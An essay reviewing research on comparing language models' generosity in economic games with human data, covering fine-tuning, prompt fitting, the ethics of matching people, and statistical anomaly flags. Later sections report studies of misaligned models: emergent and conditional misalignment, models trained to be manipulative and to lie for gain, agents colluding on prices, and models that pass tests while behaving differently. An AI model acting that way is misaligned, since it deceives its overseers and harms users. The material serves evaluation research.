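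Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a person, and gave more facts and reasons. It also affirmed the participant's plans more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisers. Both groups of participants had stated a provisional amount before the chat, which strongly predicted their final donation. Naming a figure first may have made them harder to persuade, and an adviser who endorses that figure gives them no reason to change it.

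When ChatGPT did suggest an amount, it recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers recommended. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts, whether the prompt described it as a participant or as an adviser. Maier and colleagues think it moved towards human levels of giving in conversation by accommodating the user's point of view. Testing it only with the direct question would have overestimated its typical recommendation by about £60.

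## Reasons for and against training models to match human helping

Developers can use human data both to reveal a gap between models and people and to close it. Researchers have tried to close it by inferring what people value from their behaviour, training a model on people's answers, and adjusting a model's instructions until its choices look human.

### Learning a reward from watching people

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives every situation a number, and a program learns to act so that the total is as high as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to teach small game-playing agents, which were not language models, how much to help.

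In one study, 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a simple version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in separate halves of a kitchen each had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. The participant's onions were close to the stove. The other cook, secretly a program, had a longer walk and kept signalling for help. Participants could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this left them less time to make their own soups. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

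The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from picking up an onion to putting it down. The algorithm started with an arbitrary reward function, trained an agent to maximise it, and compared how often the agent and the people reached each situation. It then raised the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent, lowered it for those they reached less often, and repeated the process. Both groups' data produced a high reward for onions in the player's own pot. With that reward scaled to 1, the reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 when learned from Latino participants and 0.08 when learned from White participants.

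A reward can be carried over to a new task, which a list of moves cannot. Oliveira and colleagues gave agents a balance of money, unpredictable expenses and an occasional salary, and let them donate one unit at a time to a poorer agent. At each step, an agent's reward was in effect

*R* = [own balance above 0] + *w* × [other's balance above 0] − [own balance at 0]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and *w* is the 0.27 or 0.08 from the kitchen. The agent with the larger *w* donated more often. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. But the researchers decided by hand that money was the equivalent of onions, and they didn't have people play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents generalised as people would.

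It is also doubtful that the algorithm learned a culture. People within each group differed far more (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21) than the two groups' averages did. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers mention gender as another influence on sharing. Participants who received onions from the program in a second round shared significantly more in the third, when the two groups no longer differed significantly. The agents learned only from the first round, and they would probably have acquired different "values" from the same people if they had learned from the third.

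### Training on answers and fitting prompts

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, is more direct. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. They used 170 of the experiments to train a model to produce each participant's answer from a description of the participant and the experimental condition, then tested it on the other 40.

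The distance in this table is the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error in predicting one person's answer, with the error measured as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Source of the answers | Distance from people | Accuracy for individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
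| Qwen2.5 14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Random resample of the human answers | 0.125 | – |

Fine-tuning brought Qwen 26% closer to the human distributions and made it 13% better than GPT-4o. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports 36% and 15% for the same work, presumably from another version. The distance can't realistically fall to zero, since even a resample of the same people differs from the original sample by 0.125. Fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap to that limit.

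However, accuracy for individuals fell, and we should expect some loss from any model that copies the spread of human answers. In the invented dictator game from earlier, 30% of people give nothing, 25% give $20, 40% give $50 and 5% give $100. A model that predicts $20 for everybody is wrong by $22 on average. A model that draws its predictions at random from the true distribution is wrong by $28 on average, even though its distribution is perfect. Kolluri and colleagues also tried a training method that contrasts different people's answers, which raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181. A developer who wants a model to match people therefore has to specify whether it should match the group's distribution of answers or each person's answer.

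Prompt fitting leaves the model unchanged. Jackson and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it had, for example, altruism at level 2 out of 5 and risk aversion at level 4, then gave it the instructions for a game. Five traits at five levels give 3,125 such characters. For each of ten game roles, the researchers looked for the mixture of characters whose choices best matched those of people in the MobLab data. Without a character, the model's choices clustered on one or two amounts. With three traits, the distributions of choices largely overlapped with the human ones in most games.

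The three traits that worked best across all the roles were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Altruism and fairness were not among them, although the roles included the dictator. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't by itself show that the model captures people's motives. In their placebo test, traits such as fondness for the smell of old books also improved the fit to individual players, because any trait makes the answers vary and gives the fitting procedure more to choose from.

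Teo doubts that either method can close the gap in strategic games. He argues that people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, whereas a model retrieves the solution from its training data. His argument can't explain the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to keep everything but GPT-4 gave away half. Jackson and colleagues' results also suggest that prompts can get a model to reproduce a group's choices quite closely, at least when researchers already have those choices to fit the prompts to.

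### The case for matching

The clearest reason to train models to match human helping is simulation. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a given population is. They consider this crucial for uses such as piloting surveys or simulating a society. If a charity wants to test an appeal on simulated donors, those donors must be only as generous as real donors.

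Matching can also be useful in a model that acts, because people plan around conduct they can predict. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) describes a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Keeping right is better only because everyone else does it, so a wheelchair that followed a different rule chosen by its designer would get in the way. Helping has conventions too. A gift much larger than is customary can embarrass the recipient or make them feel indebted.

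Oliveira and colleagues argue that a machine should learn these conventions as a child does, by observing its community, because a code that suits one culture may be unacceptable in another. They cite a study in which Maasai men played the trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local tradition of gifts, a difference that a model with one fixed standard of generosity would not account for.

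Perhaps the strongest argument for matching human data is political. If the data don't determine how generous a model is, someone at the company that makes it will decide for everyone who uses it. Sorensen and colleagues think AI systems should reflect the diversity of people's values, and they object that the usual training on human feedback fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. On this view, a developer who trains a model to split everything equally imposes a moral opinion that many people's behaviour contradicts, without giving those people a say.

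### From what people do to what a model should do

Kim and colleagues distinguish "mimetic" alignment, which imitates human activity, from "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine to values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in cases that moral philosophers commonly recognise, such as when a would-be murderer asks where your spouse is.

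One objection to training models to imitate human helping is that it commits the naturalistic fallacy. Purely factual premises don't imply a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Even if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. Likewise, the fact that about a third of people keep all the money in the dictator game doesn't show whether they should.

A defender of matching can add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agree that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also think the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have the values they observe in others.

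That last claim is too sweeping, because people also admire much of what they see in others, but the giving data support a weaker version. People give away about 28% of the money on average, while the British participants who rated the possible splits considered an equal split the most appropriate, so a developer told to copy "our values" can't match both figures.

This objection does not apply to the wheelchair, because keeping right is a convention, which is worth following only because other people follow it. Keeping most of the money in a dictator game is different, because the recipient gains nothing from other dictators doing the same. Even with the wheelchair, somebody had to judge whom it should watch. Kim and colleagues point out that it would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street.

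### Someone else's money

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes instead that a system serving someone in a particular role should follow the ideals appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant would therefore follow the ideal of a good assistant. Under this proposal, people's preferences are data from which a machine can learn an approximation of those ideals, rather than the target itself.

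If this is right, the dictator game tests a choice that an assistant seldom faces. Someone given $100 weighs a stranger's interests against their own expenses. An assistant with access to a user's $100 has no expenses of its own, and if it gave away 28% because people do on average, it would be spending the user's money without permission. If a charity used the model to distribute grants, the model would have no reason to keep 72%, since it has nobody to keep it for. In both cases, the right amount depends on what the owner of the money wants and what the recipients need or are owed, and the human average doesn't measure any of these.

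Training a model to match human helping can also teach it self-interest. In Oliveira and colleagues' donation game, the agent needed interests of its own to trade off against another's, so the researchers rewarded it for having money and penalised it for running out. The reward function they learned from people's play in the kitchen game included people's concern for themselves as well as their generosity. An assistant trained on such a reward would learn to value holding resources of its own, which its users would not normally want.

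A machine can also use the same technique to learn what someone wants and help them get it. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, whom Kim and colleagues quote, described a system that infers another actor's preferences by observing its behaviour. An assistant that infers that a cook wants to finish more soups can fetch onions for that cook without wanting soups itself. The machine learns from the human data whom it is helping and with what, but the data don't determine how selfish it should be.

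A defender of matching could answer that the baseline is the wrong one, and that researchers should observe people in the assistant's position, such as trustees who manage money for others. This would be a much better comparison, but trustees sometimes favour their friends or neglect their duties, so a developer would still have to decide which trustees to copy.

### Copying the spread

A model that matched a whole population would have to vary its choices as the population does. Suppose a model in the invented example draws each gift at random from the human distribution, and two people in identical circumstances ask it for help. The probability that they receive different amounts is

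1 − (0.30² + 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.05²) = 0.685

so more than two thirds of such pairs would be treated differently for no reason at all.

People's gifts vary just as much, but their recipients have met different givers, each free to decide about their own money. When one model makes all the decisions, the organisation that runs it is treating similar cases differently. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled. They also note that a model that copies a population will often give the answers common in that population, even if they are harmful. They suggest that restricting the model to a range of reasonable answers might help, but someone must then decide what is reasonable, and matching was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

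Variety in models' decisions has some value. If every charity used the same model with the same fixed rule, an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all. Sorensen and colleagues cite research that found more unfairness when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. But charities could avoid this by adopting different rules, which they could explain to applicants. There is also no reason to think that the proportions in a classroom game are the right odds for a lottery among applicants.

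Copying how people respond to circumstances, for instance by giving more when the need is greater, would be more defensible. Two applicants in the same position would then get the same amount. But people also respond to things that shouldn't matter. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could learn prejudice from the people it watches, as children do, and recommend filters on what it learns and does. The filters would have to come from law or principle, since the human data includes the behaviour they are meant to block.

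### When the benchmark becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. If a model gives away everything in the dictator game, that is a sign it may also be careless with money elsewhere. Training it on the classroom data until it gives as students do would remove that sign, but might not change anything else. A normal result in the dictator game would then be evidence that the training worked, but little evidence of how the model will treat a user's savings.

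A fine-tuned model can appear to answer just like people if it is tested only on experiments that were partly in its training data. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on some conditions of a set of experiments and tested it on other conditions of the same experiments. The distance between its answers and people's fell by as much as 71%, to 0.063, which is less than the 0.090 for a random resample of the human answers. On entirely new experiments, the same model's distance fell by at most 30%, to 0.153.

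Training a model to match human answers can also unintentionally change its other behaviour. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on American opinion polls, and separately on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey. Training on the polls reduced the average distance from people's answers from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions held back from training. But the model trained on *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities, and Jo describes the wider effects of such training as inherently unpredictable and unstable. Llama 3.2 1B is tiny by current standards, so larger models may be less affected.

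Developers who want to use human data to flag unusual behaviour can protect that measure by keeping some tasks out of training. Jackson and colleagues did a version of this when they inferred each player's character from some games and used it to predict the player's choices in another. Their average error was 1.11 times that of a statistical model trained on other people's choices in that game, compared with 1.43 times when a randomly drawn person's choice was used as the prediction. Such a test is informative only if the held-back task is really different from the training tasks and nobody adjusts the model after seeing the score. This is hard to guarantee for the dictator game, which has been in textbooks for decades.

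### Values in the benchmark

Using human data only as a benchmark still requires value judgements, because someone has to choose the people, the task and the measure. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether a model that represents a population should reflect global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups. It adds that the distribution of opinions changes over time and is partly a product of inequality, so copying it can seem neutral when it isn't. These objections to using human data as a training target also apply to using it as a benchmark. For example, a researcher who reports that a model is more generous than people, based on data from American students, has treated those students' generosity as the norm.

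Mistakes are easier to correct in a benchmark than in a trained model, though. If the students were a poor comparison group, another researcher can repeat the comparison with pensioners or villagers. Once a developer has trained the students' habits into a model, they affect everyone who uses it until the next version.

Defenders of matching can also argue that human data, though an imperfect guide, are less arbitrary than a designer's intuition, and that moral principles often fail to produce an answer. Kim and colleagues favour several principles, including one that says you may act on your reasons only if you could still succeed when everyone with the same reasons did the same. This rules out stealing a watch because you want it and can get away with it, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did that. But it doesn't seem to rule out a dictator keeping the whole $100 because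 the recipient can't object, since recipients still couldn't object if every dictator did that. Maximising total benefit, another of their principles, doesn't help unless you know who needs the money more.

That is a question of fact, and Kim and colleagues would use human data to help answer such questions. Their "hybrid alignment" takes its standard from principles and uses observation to find the facts needed to apply it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) likewise argues that observed facts matter to ethical judgement but don't justify it. Data on helping could tell a model how much time, effort or money a favour usually takes, what recipients resent and when they are too polite to ask. The model would then learn from people, which is much of what defenders of human data want, without having to be as selfish as people are.

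People's considered judgements are a more plausible training target than their conduct. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes copying a population from "jury pluralism", which combines the preferences of several people whose views are meant to determine the outcome. A developer could tell a jury that the money belongs to the user and ask for one rule for all similar recipients. The jury's answer would at least concern what the model should do, and the treatment of similar recipients would no longer depend on a random draw.

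Juries can be wrong. Kim and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote. Ratings of what is appropriate also can't be used as an independent check on a model once it has been trained on them, and the same is true of data on how people behave.

### Simulating people and acting for them

A simulated donor should keep the money as often as real donors do, but an assistant that handles a charity's funds has no reason to. One model may have to do both jobs, and a prompt fitted to human data affects it only during the simulation. Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, it is safer to keep the fine-tuned version separate, as Kolluri and colleagues did when they released their models for screening hypotheses before running real experiments. They warned that the closer match to human behavior might make users overconfident.

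A model can act for someone by imitating that person. If a user lets an agent handle their donations, it is reasonable for the agent to give what the user would have given. The arguments against copying a population mostly don't apply here, because both the money and the habit being copied are the user's.

It is unclear whether current models can match a particular person's choices. Jackson and colleagues looked for characters whose choices were, on average, within 10% of the range of possible choices from a person's own. They found none for 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. *BehaviorBench* (2026) gave several models a person's choices in other games and had them predict that person's gift as dictator. The average error was 19.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, apparently on a scale of 100. If the players were like those in the MobLab data, whose gifts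 had a standard deviation of 21.7, predicting the average gift for everyone would have produced an average error of at most 21.7. An agent likely to be wrong by about $20 when giving away $100 should ask the user first.

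## Using human data to flag unusual behaviour

Developers who keep human game data out of training can use it to notice when a model behaves oddly. An *anomaly flag* marks a result unusual enough to investigate, before anyone has judged whether the behaviour is bad. In the dictator game, a model that gives away everything or nothing would get a flag.

The procedure below combines practices from the studies described so far. It is not an established standard, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

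1. Fix the task and the human sample in advance. Before running the model, the researcher chooses the instructions, the people who will serve as the baseline and the size of difference that will count as a flag. Someone who chooses the baseline afterwards has too much freedom. In the Perm study of gender, the same gifts were more than four times one human average and only about a quarter above another.
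2. Run several wordings of the task that leave the payoffs unchanged.
3. Compare the level, the spread and the response to conditions. In a dictator game, these are the average gift, how much gifts vary, and how they change with the stake, the cost or the recipient's need.
4. Flag departures in either direction. Unusual generosity can do as much damage as unusual selfishness when the money belongs to a user.
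5. Investigate the cause.
6. Judge the behaviour against a separately stated standard, such as a charity's rules for awarding grants.

The third step requires three comparisons because a single score can hide large differences in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested for emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. They tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could show very different mixes of the eight kinds.

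Other models are also a useful comparison. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests. In one, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's pattern with a correlation of 0.53, better than any of the model's predictions about itself. If models mostly behave alike in some task, a model that departs from the rest is worth flagging even if many people do the same.

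### Why one wording is not enough

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games. The descriptions of each game told different stories but had the same payoffs. The researchers used some of them to fit a formula predicting a model's choices from the sums of money involved, then fitted a second formula to a description they had held back. If wording made no difference, the two formulas would match.

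The researchers measured the disagreement using total variation, which runs from 0 to 1. Across four small and mid-sized models, it averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for both the dictator and trust games. These three games, which researchers use to study kindness, were the least stable of the seven tasks.

Total variation counts small disagreements as fully as large ones, so these figures don't mean that half of the gifts changed. Another calculation from the same study makes the problem look smaller. Knowing which description a model had received explained about 8% more of the variation in its choices when it answered directly, and about 3% more when it reasoned first. But reasoning did not reliably help, since it made ultimatum choices less stable across wordings.

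A flag that appears under only one wording may be due more to that wording than to the model. Running the same wording 1,000 times instead of 100 wouldn't show whether the behaviour also appears under other wordings.

### What a flag might mean

The explanations in this table are possibilities to check, not findings.

| Flag | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Follow-up test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
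| Gives far more than people | The model confuses the amount to give with the amount to keep | It is careless with other people's money | Ask how much to keep, then say that the money belongs to a user |
| Gives far less than people | The instructions recommend keeping the money | It favours its own payoff in many tasks | Remove the recommendation and give the recipient an urgent need |
| Makes the same choice every time | One person might do the same | It ignores the facts of the case | Vary the cost and the need |
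| Does not respond when the other player can refuse | It missed the changed sentence | It doesn't anticipate how others will react | Check that it can state the payoffs, then repeat the game |
| Behaves differently at one particular value | The number resembles a textbook example | A specific cue triggers different behaviour | Try nearby values |
| Changes sharply between versions | The default settings changed | Training had a side effect on other behaviour | Rerun both versions with identical settings, then try unrelated tasks |
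| Matches people only in the familiar version | The new version changed the task for people too | Training taught it the test | Give people and the model another new version |

In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been flagged for unusual behaviour at a particular value. It offered more as proposer in the ultimatum game than it gave in the dictator game at every stake except 200,000 rupees, where it offered about 10% and gave about 16%. Testing 190,000 and 210,000 rupees would show whether the model was reacting to that specific number.

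Disguising a game is a useful check, but it doesn't always change the result. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models cooperated more than people did. Renaming the two choices "blue" and "yellow" didn't remove the difference, and neither did instructions meant to discourage explicit game theory, so the models weren't simply reacting to the game's famous name.

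None of the follow-up tests involves asking the model to explain itself. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to models and asked how they would behave, the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise found that the traits models report only weakly predict their behaviour.

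Zhang and colleagues changed how much Llama gave by altering particular internal features. If a new version of a model gives less than the old one, researchers with access to the internals of both could also check whether the same features differ between them, then restore the old values and see whether giving rises again.

### A change that looks like an improvement

Suppose the old version of a model plays a dictator game 100 times and never keeps everything, while the new version keeps everything in 30 of 100 runs. In the human baseline, 30% of people keep everything.

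On this measure, the new version matches people exactly, while the old version was 30 points away. A developer who wanted the model to resemble people would record an improvement, and comparing the new version with the human data would reveal nothing unusual.

Comparing the two versions gives a different result. Across both, the model kept everything in 30 of 200 runs, or 15%. The standard test divides the difference between the versions by the amount of variation that chance would produce if both had this rate:

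*z* = (0.30 − 0) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 5.9

Chance alone produces a *z* above 2 or below −2 about one time in 20, and a *z* of 5.9 almost never. The old version may have been capable of keeping everything, since a model that does so 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing it in 100 runs. But a rise from 3% to 30% would be large, and somebody should find out what caused it.

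It would help to know which wordings produced the 30 choices. Suppose the researcher used five wordings, with 20 runs of each. If the new version kept everything about six times under every wording, the change is broad. If it did so 20 times under one wording, 10 times under another and never under the other three, the new version probably interprets those two wordings differently. The formula gives 5.9 in both cases because it treats all 100 runs as independent, whatever their wording.

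The cause could still be harmless. The developer may have trained the new version to solve textbook problems, and it may now treat the game as one. DeepSeek-R1 behaved somewhat like this in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, where its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. The developer may also have trained the new version not to spend users' money without permission.

In that last case, the new behaviour may be better than the old. If the $100 belongs to a user who hasn't approved a gift, the model should keep all of it every time, so doing so in only 30 runs is a fault. If the model is dividing a prize between two people with equal claims, 30 is far too many, and the human figure of 30% is therefore wrong for both tasks.

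### False alarms and missed cases

A thorough check involves many comparisons. Five games, two measures and four wordings already make 40. At the usual 5% level, each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a flag when nothing has changed. If the 40 tests are independent, the expected number of false flags is

40 × 0.05 = 2

and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A developer who investigated every flag would therefore almost always have one to look into, even if the new version were identical to the old one.

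The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A result must then be significant at the 0.125% level, which raises the required *z* from 1.96 to about 3.23. The chance of any false flag falls to about 5%. The change in the example would still stand out easily.

With the correction, the test would often miss smaller changes. Suppose the true rate of keeping everything rises from 10% to 25%, and the researcher runs each version 100 times. The test detects this change about 80% of the time without the correction, but only about 33% of the time with it.

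Increasing the number of runs to about 210 per version would bring the detection rate back to 80%, and running a model is cheap compared with recruiting people. But very large samples also produce flags for trivial differences, which is another reason to decide in advance how large a difference must be to count.

It takes less compute to run all 40 tests at the 5% level, then repeat only the flagged ones with fresh runs and keep a flag if the second result is significant in the same direction. A false flag passes both rounds with probability 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%, the same as under the correction. The change from 10% to 25% passes both rounds about 64% of the time, almost twice as often as it passes a single corrected test of 100 runs.

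In practice, the tests are rarely independent. If 40 comparisons all use the same human sample and those people happened to be unusually generous, many false flags will appear together. Removing them requires a second human sample, because the error is in the human baseline and rerunning the model won't correct it.

### Teo's four tests

Teo proposes tests with a related purpose, which is to separate human-like departures from the textbook solution from those typical of a model. He starts from two equations:

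human choice = textbook solution + *δ*

model's choice = textbook solution

Here *δ* is the human departure that Teo attributes to limited calculation. He expects *δ* to be about zero for models in well-known games, where they can retrieve the solution.

The dictator game contradicts this. Its textbook solution is to give nothing, so *δ* is the size of the gift, and GPT-4 gave more than people did. Teo's own table of evidence lists similar results. In a prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. He summarises the studies as showing that models are "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people, but in these two games, being fairer or more cooperative means moving away from the Nash equilibrium.

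Some evidence does fit his claim. DeepSeek-R1 gave away almost nothing in the dictator role, and one study in his table found that models with stronger reasoning moved closer to the textbook solution in the ultimatum game. A defender could say that generous models retrieve advice about fairness instead of the equilibrium. That would keep the idea of retrieval but give up the prediction that *δ* is zero.

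The tests could still be useful without the theory. One way to examine them is to apply them to a simple program that always gives half.

| Test | Teo's criterion for a human-like departure | A program that always gives half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence on conditions | *δ* varies with features such as the stake, the opponent or the framing | Passes if *δ* is in dollars, because half of a larger stake is more money |
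| Asymmetry | The distribution of *δ* has a skewness beyond 0.5 in a predicted direction | Has no skewness at a fixed stake, because every gift is the same |
| Path dependence | In repeated play, a player's last choice helps predict the next | Cannot pass, because its choices never vary |
| Robustness to paraphrase | Across five or more paraphrases, the standard deviation is less than 0.2 of the mean | Passes perfectly |

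A program that only halves a number can therefore pass two of the four tests. It would fail the first if the researcher measured shares instead of dollars, so that test needs a more careful definition.

The asymmetry test is also fragile, because 5% of a group can determine whether its giving shows a clear asymmetry. In the invented dictator game from earlier, where 5% of people give the whole $100, the skewness is 0.65. If that 5% gave $50 instead, the skewness would be −0.12.

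For path dependence, Teo suggests a regression for people and a different statistical test for models, so a difference in results could come from the methods. Comparing path dependence in people and models is still a sound idea. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma* warns that a model may briefly match human cooperation without matching how it develops over repeated rounds. A single-round comparison would miss this difference.

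People often choose differently when the wording changes, but the paraphrase test assumes they don't. Their choices changed between games that differed only in verbs such as "boost" and "steal". Teo might not count these as paraphrases, but the payoffs were identical.

All four tests would be more informative if researchers applied them to people and models in the same task and compared the results, instead of using fixed thresholds. Teo reports no new data, so nobody knows how often people would pass. Passing would show only that a departure resembles a human one, and many human departures are undesirable.

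### Do flags predict conduct outside games?

Even for people, there are legitimate questions about how well economic games correspond to real-world behaviour, as Niszczota and Antoniou acknowledge. Direct evidence for models is scarce.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained two variants of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The "rational" variant learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" variant learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if the other player acted as it did.

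The researchers then had pairs of identical agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. The table shows the results when the prompt emphasised long-run profit. Cooperation here means that the second player cooperates after the first has cooperated.

| Agent | Cooperation in the game | Price as a seller |
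| --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-4o | Almost universal | Highest, close to 1.93 |
| Rational variant | 0% | In between |
| Moral variant | 89% | Lowest, but above 1.47 |

Someone comparing the rational variant with the original would have flagged a collapse in cooperation, but the rational variant's prices were better for customers. Cooperation between two sellers is often collusion, and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't include the customers who pay for it. However, the moral variant cooperated a great deal and charged the least, so the amount of cooperation in the game didn't predict the price.

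Training on the game changed how the agents set prices, so behaviour in the two settings is connected. But Lu and colleagues ran each pairing only three times per prompt, using variants of a single model that they had trained to behave differently. Their results can't show whether differences that arise on their own, such as those between two commercial models, would carry over from the game to pricing in the same way.

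Choices in more realistic dilemmas may be better predictors of behaviour. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) infers a model's values from its choices in scenarios that involve deception, power-seeking and similar risks. Many of these values predicted risky behaviour, including on HarmBench, a separate set of tests. But these dilemmas are much more similar to the risky behaviour than dividing $100 is.

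Even a scenario that closely resembles a test may not predict how models behave in it. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of existing tests and observed how models behaved in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests averaged only 0.14, though it was 0.56 for one test, on misaligned behaviour by AI agents. These correlations measure whether the new scenarios identify the situations in which a given model behaves worse, not which models behave worse overall, so they are only indirect evidence about flags. Still, if scenarios written to imitate a test predict behaviour in it this poorly, a dictator game probably can't predict it much better.

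### Harmful models that play nicely

The most direct check would be to give these games to models deliberately trained to misbehave, but no such results seem to exist for the dictator or trust game. The closest work is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* by Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), who trained seven models to answer personality questionnaires as an extremely manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic person would. They used only about 140 questionnaire items to train the version that combined all three traits.

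| Behaviour | Before training | Combined version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses harm that is wrong on any common moral theory | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Lies to gain money at another player's expense, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| Tells a truth that benefits the other player, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.31 |

The last task most resembles a giving game, because honesty benefits the other player and the speaker loses little or nothing by it. The combined version scored almost the same as the original models on this task, even though it endorsed harm twice as often. Models trained only on narcissism differed more clearly, with their score falling to 1.81.

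A harmful model could still play generously, either because its faults lie elsewhere or because it has too little to gain by playing selfishly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model can also look sound on standard tests and misbehave under a different prompt, even a harmless-sounding one. A flag can give a reason to investigate, but a lack of flags is poor evidence that a model is safe.

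### What developers would need to report

Other people can check a flag only if they know how the developer made the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, includes rules for human baselines that would also suit games. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why.

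*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that reports across the industry were weak at giving example test items and describing in detail how the developers had obtained the models' answers. A reader would need both the items and that detail to repeat a comparison based on games, where a single verb can change the result. It would take a separate survey of developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, to find out whether they already compare giving or trust with human data.
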